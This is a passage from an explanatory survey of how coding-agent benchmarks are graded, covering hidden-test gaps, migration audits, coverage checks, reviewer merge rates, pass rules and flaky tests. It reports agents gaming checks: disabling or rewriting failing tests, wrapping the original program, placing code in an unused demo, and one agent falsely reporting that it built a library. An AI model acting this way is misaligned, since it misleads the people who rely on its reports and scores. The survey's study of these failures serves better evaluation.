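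The parking program that applies the limit too early contains no such trick. It passes both visible tests and fails the hidden one, as does a program that merely stores the answers 1,500 and 360. Both programs have a gap of 100 points between their visible and hidden test scores, so the gap alone can't show whether an agent cheated.

Several of the paper's results suggest that ordinary bugs are the more common cause. Deliberate exploits were rare among the programs the researchers classified. In a typical failure, an agent wrote separate code for each database feature, and the parts did not share the information a combined query needs. That program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if agents fail because combining features is difficult.

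The researchers also tried adding combination tests to the visible suite. If agents neglected combinations only because no visible test rewarded them, this should have closed the gap. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but with 11 hidden tests that is a difference of only about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

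A final case is a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, independently of SpecBench, using a standard collection of more than 900 C programs as tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments, because its developers' tests contained only valid programs. It passed over 97% of the hidden tests that combine features in valid programs. The compiler can't have exploited SpecBench's visible tests, because they played no part in its development. Zhao and colleagues also count this gap as reward hacking, but "incomplete testing" describes it better.

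The gap is still a useful measure of how far visible tests overstate quality if the hidden score is reported with it. Without that score, a gap of zero can be misleading, since some compilers in the study had one because they failed every test. More behavioural tests can fix this blind spot if they use several features at once, like the full game sessions in *GameEngineBench*.

### Correct behaviour from the old program

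More tests don't help when the task is to replace a program's technology and keep its behaviour. The old program already behaves correctly, so it passes any test that a correct migration passes. The agents in *RepoMod-Bench* that wrapped the original program took advantage of this.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds one check before the tests and another after them. Its 20 tasks require moving whole open-source projects to another language, framework, platform or build tool. Eight models, run at various reasoning-effort settings, made 520 attempts.

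| Stage | Question | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration audit | Has the new technology really replaced the old? | 520 | 340 |
| Behavioural tests | Does the program give every result that the original gave? | 340 | 88 |
| Agentic verification | Can six other agents find a difference? | 88 | 28 |

In the audit, a language model reads the old and new code and answers a list of questions about the project, such as whether the old implementation still does the work. It must cite evidence for each failure. The model answers every question three times, and the majority answer counts. A submission that fails any question is rejected.

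The behavioural tests compare the new program with 130,118 results recorded from the original, and every one must match. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% matched at least 99% of the results, but only 26% matched all of them.

In the last stage, six coding agents each have an hour to find a difference that the fixed tests missed. Five search in an assigned area, and one can search anywhere. To report a difference, an agent has to supply a test that the original program passes and the new one fails, and the failure must recur three times. In one case, a library for the YAML file format had been ported from Go to Zig. The original accepts times with a comma before the fractions of a second, but the new version treats them as ordinary text.

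118 runs would have passed on the behavioural tests alone. Thirty of these failed the audit, the verifying agents found differences in another 60, and only 28 passed all three stages.

Five of the 30 runs translated cmark, a program that converts formatted text, from C to Rust almost line by line instead of copying it untouched. They met seven of the eight audit criteria but kept the original's manual memory management, and so lost the safety that is the usual reason for moving to Rust. That is a reasonable objection to these translations, but the agents never saw the audit criteria. Whether it was fair to fail them depends on how clearly the instruction asked for a redesign, just as the fairness of a hidden test depends on the specification.

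The results of the third stage depend heavily on which models search for differences. The two verifiers that used Claude Opus 5 found differences in 55.7% and 53.4% of the 88 submissions, while the other four found them in 22% to 26%. Without those two, 46 submissions would have passed instead of 28. Better verifiers will therefore lower the scores of unchanged programs, so a fair comparison with older results requires regrading the old submissions.

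This method also needs an original program whose behaviour is correct by definition. A benchmark with only a plain-language specification could compare submissions with its reference solution, but the verifiers would then report every arbitrary choice in that solution, such as returning error code 422, as a requirement.

### A library that nothing uses

An agent can also write new code that passes the tests but put it in the wrong place. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original uses the web framework React, and the agent had to reproduce its behaviour as a reusable library in another framework, Angular. A library displays nothing by itself, so the 222 Playwright tests run on a small demo application that is supposed to use it.

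Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made nine attempts each. They could never read the tests, but in two thirds of the attempts they could run them and see each test's name and result.

| | Agents could not run the tests | Agents could run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 12 |
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 in 11 runs, 161 in the other |
| Runs in which part of the library was missing or unused | 0 | 7 |

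(In the run with 161, the agent never started the tests.)

The instructions explicitly asked for reusable building blocks rather than a demo, but in the seven runs the agent built functions such as sorting and row selection directly into the demo. Sometimes the library contained a second, unused version of them. One run produced no library, only a demo in a single file of 1,758 lines, although the agent reported that it had implemented the reusable parts.

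To find unused code, Ma and colleagues replaced a library function with one that does nothing and reran the tests. In one run with a perfect score, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the demo was not using the library. In another perfect run, 12 of the 29 failed, as they should when the demo uses the library. The method resembles mutation testing, but it shows which code the tests reach rather than how strict they are.

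One table of results from two models can't show how common the problem is. The study supports the usual practice of keeping agents from running the hidden tests, but it also suggests a better test design. When the agents could not run the tests, they built no demo, so the researchers wrote one for each library. A grader could always supply its own demo that calls the library as another developer would. An unused or missing library would then fail ordinary behavioural tests. The interface contract would have to specify the library's names in advance, whereas this task let the agent choose them.

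### Deleted tests and deleted code

An agent working on a project that has its own tests can remove or disable the tests that fail. In *FreshBrew*, May, Misra and colleagues (2025) asked agents to move 228 Java projects from Java 8 to Java 17. One agent changed the build file so that two failing tests no longer ran. Another rewrote a test to skip itself on newer versions of Java. A grader can restore the original test files, but it can't simply restore the build file, because a migration often has to change it.

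May and colleagues check test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. A migration succeeds only if the project compiles, its original tests pass, and coverage falls by no more than five percentage points. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed the tests on 63.2% of projects but met all three conditions on only 52.3%. The coverage rule rejected about one in six of the migrations that had passed the tests.

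The researchers chose the limit after examining 50 attempts. Honest changes reduced coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop of more than five points came from cheating. But many cheating attempts also reduced coverage by less than five points, so the rule catches only the obvious cases.

A check on coverage percentage also catches deleted tests better than deleted code. Suppose a program has 1,000 lines, of which the tests run 800. If an agent deletes the tests for 100 of those lines, coverage falls from 80% to 70%, and the migration fails. If it deletes the 100 lines as well, the tests run 700 of the remaining 900 lines, or 78%, and the migration passes even though users have lost a feature. Comparing the number of covered lines as well as the percentage would reveal the loss.

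Coverage also counts lines that tests run without checking the result. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes that coding agents made to test files in public projects and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit ones. An agent that has lost coverage could therefore restore it by adding tests that accept any result.

### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

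Even if a program behaves correctly and does the work in the right place, its code may be too confusing or repetitive to keep. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with a reviewer's judgement on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, one per task, and found that none could be merged into a project's official code without further work.

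Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one did not implement the feature correctly. The reviewers estimated that repairing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each of the 18 tasks, so the patches were still useful.

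In a larger comparison, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide what enters a project. They reviewed 296 patches by five models for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. To correct for the reviewers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have a corrected rate of 50%.

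After the correction, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Without the correction, it was 35 points lower. About half of the patches that passed would not have been merged.

Reviewers rejected some patches for poor style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Better tests could have caught these false passes, which account for part of the difference. Unlike human developers, the agents also had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments. The newest model compared was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the difference may be smaller for current agents.

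*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) searches for unnecessary changes in patches that passed. It undoes one change at a time and repeats the tests that the agent had run. If they still pass, the change was probably unnecessary, although it might handle a case that no test covers. The method needs a reliable test command and a patch with at least two separate code changes, and 1,027 of 6,724 patches met these requirements.

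### Adding a review to the score

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on 20 programming projects, mostly in C++, with hidden tests counting for 80% of the score and code review for 20%. In the review, scripts check for clear violations, such as a forbidden library, and a language model judges whether the code follows the rest of the specification. Codex with GPT-5 scored 76.7 on the tests and 82.3 in the review, for a weighted total of 77.8.

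The review found problems that the tests missed. Some agents finished their code but never uploaded it to the shared project. Others used forbidden parts of the standard library or changed files they were told to leave alone.

Because the two scores are added together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. An agent asked to write a sorting function by hand could call the one in the standard library instead, pass every test, and still score 80 points with the worst possible review. On the harder tasks, Codex with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 32 on the tests but 83 in the review, so the review contributed 17 of its 42 points even though most of its code did not work. SWE Refactor Bench avoids both results by setting the score to zero when the code fails its audit.

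### Are tests the wrong target?

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that current benchmarks measure the wrong thing because hidden tests check only local behaviour and can't distinguish good code from code that merely works. An agent can pass them all while making a project worse in ways a reviewer would notice immediately. They propose keeping tests that allow different designs and adding rules that any good solution should satisfy: it should reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and keep the dependencies between its parts in order. They work at Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, but METR's results support their main point.

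They also admit that nobody has fully solved the problem of stating such rules precisely enough for a grader without dictating the design. Until then, someone has to judge, and both people and models make mistakes:

| Who judged | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The audit model of Hong and colleagues | Two researchers, on 156 runs | They agreed on 89.7%. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model was stricter |
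| The review model of Lu and colleagues | A majority of human reviewers, on broken rules | They agreed on 85.2% |
| The maintainers in METR's study | The projects' earlier decisions to merge | They accepted 68% of the merged patches |
| Maintainers who merged agents' speed improvements | Measured speed | 9 of 30 changes made no significant difference or slowed the program down |

The last row comes from *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which shows that even a real decision to merge is weak evidence that a change does what its description promises. For this kind of work, a repeatable measurement would have been more reliable than the reviewer's judgement.

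An agreement of 85% may be too low for a judge with the power to reject submissions. Suppose 200 submissions pass the tests and 20 of them break a rule. A judge that is right 85% of the time in both groups catches 17 of the 20, but it also rejects 27 of the 180 that follow the rules, so most of its rejections are wrong. If the review counts for only 20% of the score, as in ProjDevBench, wrongly flagged submissions lose fewer points, but so do those that break a rule.

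Hong and colleagues reduce the danger by asking narrow questions and taking the majority of three answers to each. All three answers agreed 96.3% of the time. But a submission must pass every question, and 35 of the 340 that passed the audit had at least one two-to-one vote. The audit's errors mattered little, since 12 of the 14 runs it was too strict in rejecting would also have failed the behavioural tests.

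Some requirements can be checked without a model's judgement. A script can find a forbidden library, replacing a function with one that does nothing can expose unused code, and a fault reported by the verifying agents counts only if a test confirms it. A model's opinion is then needed only for questions such as whether the code is readable. Scoring those separately would keep the model's mistakes out of the verdict on whether the program works.

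## Strictness, coverage and unreliable tests

A grader that relies on tests alone still has to combine hundreds of results into one verdict. SWE-bench, *Zero2Repo* and many other benchmarks use the all-pass rule, which gives credit only if every hidden test passes. Under this rule, each additional test raises the chance of catching a defect but also of rejecting a correct program.

### The trade-off in numbers

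Suppose each test wrongly fails a correct program with probability f, independently of the other tests. The program passes one test with probability 1 − f and all n tests with probability (1 − f)^n. Now suppose another program has a defect that each test catches with probability d. The defect escapes only if all n tests miss it. This gives two rates:

- chance that a correct program fails = 1 − (1 − f)^n
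- chance that the defect escapes = (1 − d)^n

The table shows both rates for f = 0.1% and d = 2%.

| Tests | Correct program fails | Defect escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 82% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 13% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost never |

Doubling the suite from 100 to 200 tests may be worthwhile, since it catches another 11% of the defective programs and rejects another 9% of the correct ones. Going from 200 to 1,000 is not worthwhile, because it catches less than 2% more of the defective programs and rejects another 45% of the correct ones. The larger suite helps more when defects are rarer. A defect that each test has only a 0.1% chance of catching escapes 200 tests 82% of the time and 1,000 tests 37% of the time.

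Real suites are large enough for this to matter. Yang and colleagues had an agent write the tests for *ProgramBench*, and the median task has 770 of them. With f = 0.1%, the all-pass rule would reject 54% of correct programs on such a task. Keeping that share below 5% would require f to be below 0.007%, or about one wrong failure in 15,000.

### When tests fail together

Flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same program, seldom fail independently. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 Java projects whose test suites had each run 10,000 times. Of the 810 flaky tests, 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same runs, and the average cluster had 13.5 tests. The main causes were network problems and unstable external dependencies, which can make every test that needs the same connection fail together.

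Suppose 1,000 tests form 100 groups of ten, and the tests in a group always fail together. For a correct program, the suite behaves like 100 independent tests, so the all-pass rule rejects 9.5% of correct programs instead of 63%. The average partial score stays the same, but each incident now makes ten tests fail at once.

Overlap between tests also weakens detection. If 200 tests form 100 pairs, and the two tests in each pair always catch the same defects, the defect from the table escapes 13% of the time instead of 1.8%. Tests of one kind can all miss the same kind of defect. In *GameEngineBench*, the unit tests caught none of the 67 mutants with errors in the exchange between the server and other players, while the full-session tests caught 85%. More unit tests would not have helped, because unit tests run without a game world and can't observe that exchange. Without the full-session tests,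 each agent's score would have been 13 to 21 points higher.

An average detection rate can hide such a blind spot. Suppose each test has a 4% chance of catching any given defect in one half of all defects, and no chance of catching those in the other half. The average detection rate is 2%, but about 50% of the defects escape even with 200 tests. The simple formulas therefore overstate false fails and understate escapes when tests are correlated.

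### How grading errors distort scores

Let p be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, a the grader's false-pass rate and b its false-fail rate. The agent's score is made up of correct programs that the grader accepts and wrong ones that it accepts:

- observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If the tests pass a = 10% of wrong programs and fail b = 5% of correct ones, an agent that truly solves 12% of the tasks gets 11.4 points for correct programs and 8.8 for wrong ones, for a score of about 20%. An agent that solves 90% gets 85.5 points for correct programs and 1 for wrong ones, for a score of 86.5%. False passes therefore matter most for weak agents, which submit many wrong programs, and false fails matter most for strong ones. The two errors cancel out when the true solve rate p is a ÷ (a + b), here 67%. They also multiply every difference between agents by 1 − a − b, so the true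 gap of 78 points between these two is measured as about 66.

Anyone who knows a and b can reverse the formula:

- p = (observed score − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

In practice, hardly anyone knows them. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found that in 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks the reference solution still got full marks with one piece removed, and that 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted a defective output. These are shares of tasks, not of wrong submissions, so they can't replace *a* in the formula. The false-pass rate probably differs between agents too, since a nearly complete program is more likely to pass than an empty one.

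False passes also limit what an agent can gain from repeated attempts. Suppose the agent that solves 12% keeps trying until the grader accepts a program, with the same chances each time. Only 11.4 of every 20.2 accepted programs are correct, so the final program has a 56% chance of being correct, however many attempts the agent makes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on reviving old software, notes this limit. While building and auditing their tasks, its researchers found 28 faults in their own graders, of which 24 caused false fails and 2 caused false passes. They had first blamed the model in all but one case. The true share of faults that cause false passes may well be higher, because people investigate an unexpected failure more readily than a success.

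### Near misses in Zero2Repo

*Zero2Repo* applies the all-pass rule to suites of 80 to 585 tests. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published results for 18 configurations (combinations of a model and an agent scaffold), each of which attempted all 17 tasks once. GPT-6 Astra with Codex solved the most tasks, 15. On the other two, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode solved 14, and the two weakest configurations solved one each.

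| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 134 |
| Passed at least 99%, but not all | 23 |
| Passed 95% to 99% | 57 |
| Passed 90% to 95% | 15 |
| Passed less than 90% | 26 |
| Reached the two-hour limit | 28 |
| Ended without a submission | 19 |
| Reached a token limit, or the tests broke off | 4 |

Of the 121 submissions that the grader judged and failed, 95 passed at least 90% of their tests. Each of these could be a program with small defects or a correct program that failed because of a faulty test. Yang and colleagues did not trace the failed tests to their causes, but their results allow a rough check. If each test had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, a perfect agent would fail about five of the 17 tasks. GPT-6 Astra failed only two, so the true rate is probably lower.

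On a task about the YAML file format, three runs by two different models each failed exactly two of the 507 tests. If they were the same two tests, the models may have made the same mistake, or the tests may require something that the specification leaves open. Three other runs passed all 507 tests, so it is possible to pass them all.

The remaining 51 unsuccessful runs were never fully graded, so their zeros are weak evidence about the quality of the code. Qwen3.8 Max accounts for ten of the 28 runs that reached the time limit. The grader judged only six of the model's 17 runs, and all six passed, so its score of 6 out of 17 depends heavily on its speed.

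The ranking is also uncertain because there are only 17 tasks, with one run each. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, a score of 15 out of 17 is compatible with a true success rate from about 66% to 97%. GPT-6 Astra solved only 12 tasks when it ran in OpenCode instead of Codex, but Yang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the scaffold from chance.

### Comparing the pass rules

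A different pass rule would change *Zero2Repo*'s ranking considerably. If passing 95% of the tests were enough, instead of all of them, four of the top five configurations would solve all 17 tasks. Among them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Claude Code would rise from 10 solved tasks to 17, overtaking Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode, which would rise from 14 to 16.

The earlier example, with 100 independent tests, f = 0.1% and d = 2%, shows what such a threshold changes:

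| Rule | Correct program fails | Program with the defect passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tests must pass | 9.5% | 13% |
| Any 95 tests must pass | almost never | 98% |
| 20 chosen tests must pass | 2.0% | 67% |

A threshold protects correct programs from a few bad tests, even if nobody knows which tests are bad. But it also lets programs with small defects pass. A brokerage program that charges the wrong fee might fail only one test in 100, and any threshold of 99% or lower would accept it.

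The best argument for the all-pass rule is that a defect that affects few tests can still affect every customer. An average score can obscure such defects. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng and colleagues found that agents scored over 98% on average on the tests of existing functions but passed all of these tests in only 70% to 88% of the tasks, which means that they broke something that used to work in the other 12% to 30%.

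The all-pass rule is safest when a task has few tests and their results are stable. *GameEngineBench* has about ten tests per task. It regraded all 1,210 submissions on fresh machines, and 10 of 11,307 individual test results changed, but no verdict did. A changed result can alter the verdict only if every other test passes, so the submissions with changed results must also have failed for another reason.

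*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case for partial scores. Experienced engineers wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks, which are mostly new changes to open-source projects. Each task has several weighted criteria, nearly all of them automated checks. Seven models attempted every task five times. Four of the models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so an all-pass score would have placed them close together. Their partial scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three.

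Partial scores also limit the harm from isolated bad tests. If a correct program is run against 1,000 tests with f = 0.1%, it fails one test on average and loses 0.1% of its score. Under the all-pass rule, it fails 63% of the time.

However, a high partial score doesn't mean the program is usable. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, gives each run an overall score, but a run passes only if it meets every separate threshold. Most runs that outscored the human reference solution still missed at least one threshold, while some passing runs scored no higher than the reference. A partial score also depends on how the author divides the work into tests, as with SCARFBENCH's pooled scores.

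A required core keeps the all-pass rule for the tests that matter most. Vrdoljak and colleagues use it in two forms. If a program fails a "blocker", its score can't exceed a fixed limit, for example 0.60. If it fails a "gate", such as the rule against changing the project's own tests, it scores 0. Blockers lowered the scores of 274 of the 3,495 runs, and gates set 80 to zero. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have gained 3.7 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues write that the ranking would not have changed, but by their own figures Grok 4.6 would have risen from seventh place to fifth. (The bottom three models are too close to separate statistically.)

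The gates need especially careful checking, because one mistake in a gate removes the credit for everything else a program does correctly. On a task about cancelling queued jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero in every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues present this as the clearest case of a gate catching bad behaviour, but they list an independent audit of their graders as future work.

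Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) give no partial credit on the core criteria in *sudo L7*. Their 60 tasks have 1,287 criteria, which cover honest reporting and good judgement as well as working code. Only 374 of these, about six per task, are core, and an attempt fails if it misses any of them. They defend this strictness by comparing the agent to a colleague whose whole report a reader would doubt after finding one overstated claim in it.

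Limiting the core to six criteria reduces false fails. If each criterion wrongly failed 1% of good attempts, requiring all 22 criteria of a typical task would reject 20% of them, compared with 6% for six criteria. But *sudo L7* uses a language model to judge the criteria, with test results only as evidence. In a study of three other candidate models, each agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of the criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. If such disagreements were independent, the model and the engineer would differ on at least one of six criteria in about 60% of attempts. Not every difference would change the verdict, but requiring fewer criteria is not enough if the individual judgments are unreliable.

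A suite with hundreds of automated tests probably works best with a required core and a separate partial score. The suite's author should choose the core before seeing any agent's results, because that choice can decide the ranking.

### Flaky tests and changing environments

A test that checks for an unstated requirement rejects the same correct program every time, so rerunning it doesn't help. Flaky tests give wrong results only on some runs, often because of timing, a network connection or limited computing power. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023) tried 16 combinations of processor, memory, disk and network settings and found that nearly half of the flaky tests were sensitive to them. Reading a test's code is not a reliable way to tell whether it is flaky. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that the code often lacks the necessary information,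 because flakiness also depends on the environment the test runs in.

The usual remedy is to run the reference solution many times before release and repair or remove any test that ever fails. Ten runs are too few to reliably catch a test that fails 1% of the time. It has a 90% chance of passing all ten, and catching it with 95% certainty takes about 300 runs. Instability is easier to detect across a whole suite. If each of 1,000 independent tests fails 0.1% of the time, 63% of complete runs contain a failure, so ten runs will almost certainly show that something is wrong, but they will expose only some of the unstable tests.

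Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, measured how often verdicts change in practice. They took 1,929 archived verdicts on patches for SWE-bench Verified and graded each patch six more times, three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core. Only two patches gave inconsistent results, both on the same task. Another 23 patches (1.2%) got the same verdict in all six runs, but it differed from the archived one:

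- Nine depended on a web page that the sealed containers could not reach.
- Seven differed because the list of required tests had changed.
- Seven had no known cause, and the difference disappeared on a second computer.

When the researchers used newly built images, 16 verdicts (0.8%) changed. Repeating the tests in one unchanged environment would have revealed almost none of these changes. A benchmark should therefore repeat the control with its reference solutions whenever the images or machines change. The changed verdicts did not affect which agent came first in the archive, but it led by 13 tasks, and they might have changed the winner if the lead had been smaller.

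### Anthropic's study of resource limits

Resource limits affect the agent's work more than the grading of a finished patch. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors.

The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced each task's recommended memory and processor allowance. Container software has two settings: the amount it reserves for a container and the limit above which it stops the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief peak in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider tolerated such peaks.

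Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, keeping the Claude model, the agent scaffold and the tasks the same.

| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

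Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but hardly raised the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra resources made some tasks easier. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data science libraries, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models do the mathematics with Python's standard library and need far less memory, so the limit affects which strategy succeeds.

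The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran each of 227 problems ten times, and the score rose by 1.54 points with five times the usual memory. The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models, but its size varied. Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously.

Ding and colleagues found that a severe shortage of processor time had almost no effect. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because Ding and colleagues limited the processor while grading existing patches, whereas Anthropic limited the agents' resources while they worked.

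Anthropic recommends that benchmarks publish the reserved amount and the hard limit for each task. The hard limit should be high enough to prevent needless crashes but low enough that scores at the two settings don't differ by more than chance. Anthropic also suggests running evaluations at different times on several days, and distrusting any lead of less than 3 points unless both results come from the same documented setup.

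Chance in the agents' own behaviour also affects scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Repeating runs reduces this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the statistical uncertainty from the choice of tasks was 3.3 to 5.5 points in either direction, compared with 0.4 to 1.9 points from repeated runs.

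Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. It first ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models seldom reach. When Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for the earlier version 2.1, pass rates rose most where agents had failed because of unsuitable resources, faulty instructions or software that had changed since the task was created.

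### Void attempts and reruns

If the container software fails, the attempt should get no verdict. Time and token limits are harder to classify, because an agent may reach them because it is slow or because the service running the model is overloaded. *Zero2Repo* fails an agent that runs out of time, while *GameEngineBench* grades the work as it stands. Heiner and colleagues discard and rerun attempts that reach the five-hour limit. Vrdoljak and colleagues do the same with runs that reach the limit on steps or output.

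This choice can decide a close ranking. Vrdoljak and colleagues replaced 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash because they had reached a limit. If the 27 runs had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5 would have fallen from 67.3% to about 64%, nearly level with GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%. Gemini would have fallen from 40% to about 36%. These are worst cases, since unfinished work might have earned partial credit. Users who have to wait for a result would still want to know how often an agent fails to finish, so a leaderboard should at least publish the number of such runs.

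Leaving out whole tasks creates a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could be anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500.

When a test looks flaky, the obvious response is to run it again and accept the program if any run succeeds. This rule rescues correct programs, but it also favours unstable ones. Suppose a correct program fails 9.5% of its runs because of flaky tests, and a faulty program passes half of its runs because its parts sometimes finish in the wrong order. If the runs are independent, the possible rules give these results:

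| Rule | Correct program rejected | Unstable program accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 9.5% | 50% |
| At least one of three runs passes | 0.1% | 88% |
| At least two of three runs pass | 2.5% | 50% |
| All three runs pass | 26% | 13% |

Ding and colleagues found a possible case of this. One Python patch that SWE-Bench Pro's official grader had rejected passed one run and failed all the others under the same conditions. A grader that requires only one passing run would have accepted it. The researchers did not determine whether the patch or the test was unstable.

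Repeating only the failed attempts also biases the score, because verdicts can then change only from fail to pass. The grader should fix the number of runs in advance and apply it to passes and failures alike. As with failed builds, running the reference solution alongside the submission helps to find the cause. If the reference fails the same test, the attempt should be void. *GameEngineBench* reports one such test, which failed two reference solution runs on busy machines but passed when repeated on an idle one. If the reference passes every time and the submission only sometimes, the submission is probably unstable. An unstable parking service could charge some drivers the wrong price, so the failure should stand.

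Scores from before and after a flaky test is repaired or a limit is changed may not be comparable. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show whether old results still hold. The first number changes for new tasks or different resources, and agents must then be rerun. The second changes for corrected tests, and stored submissions must then be regraded. The third changes for edits such as better documentation, which leave old results valid.
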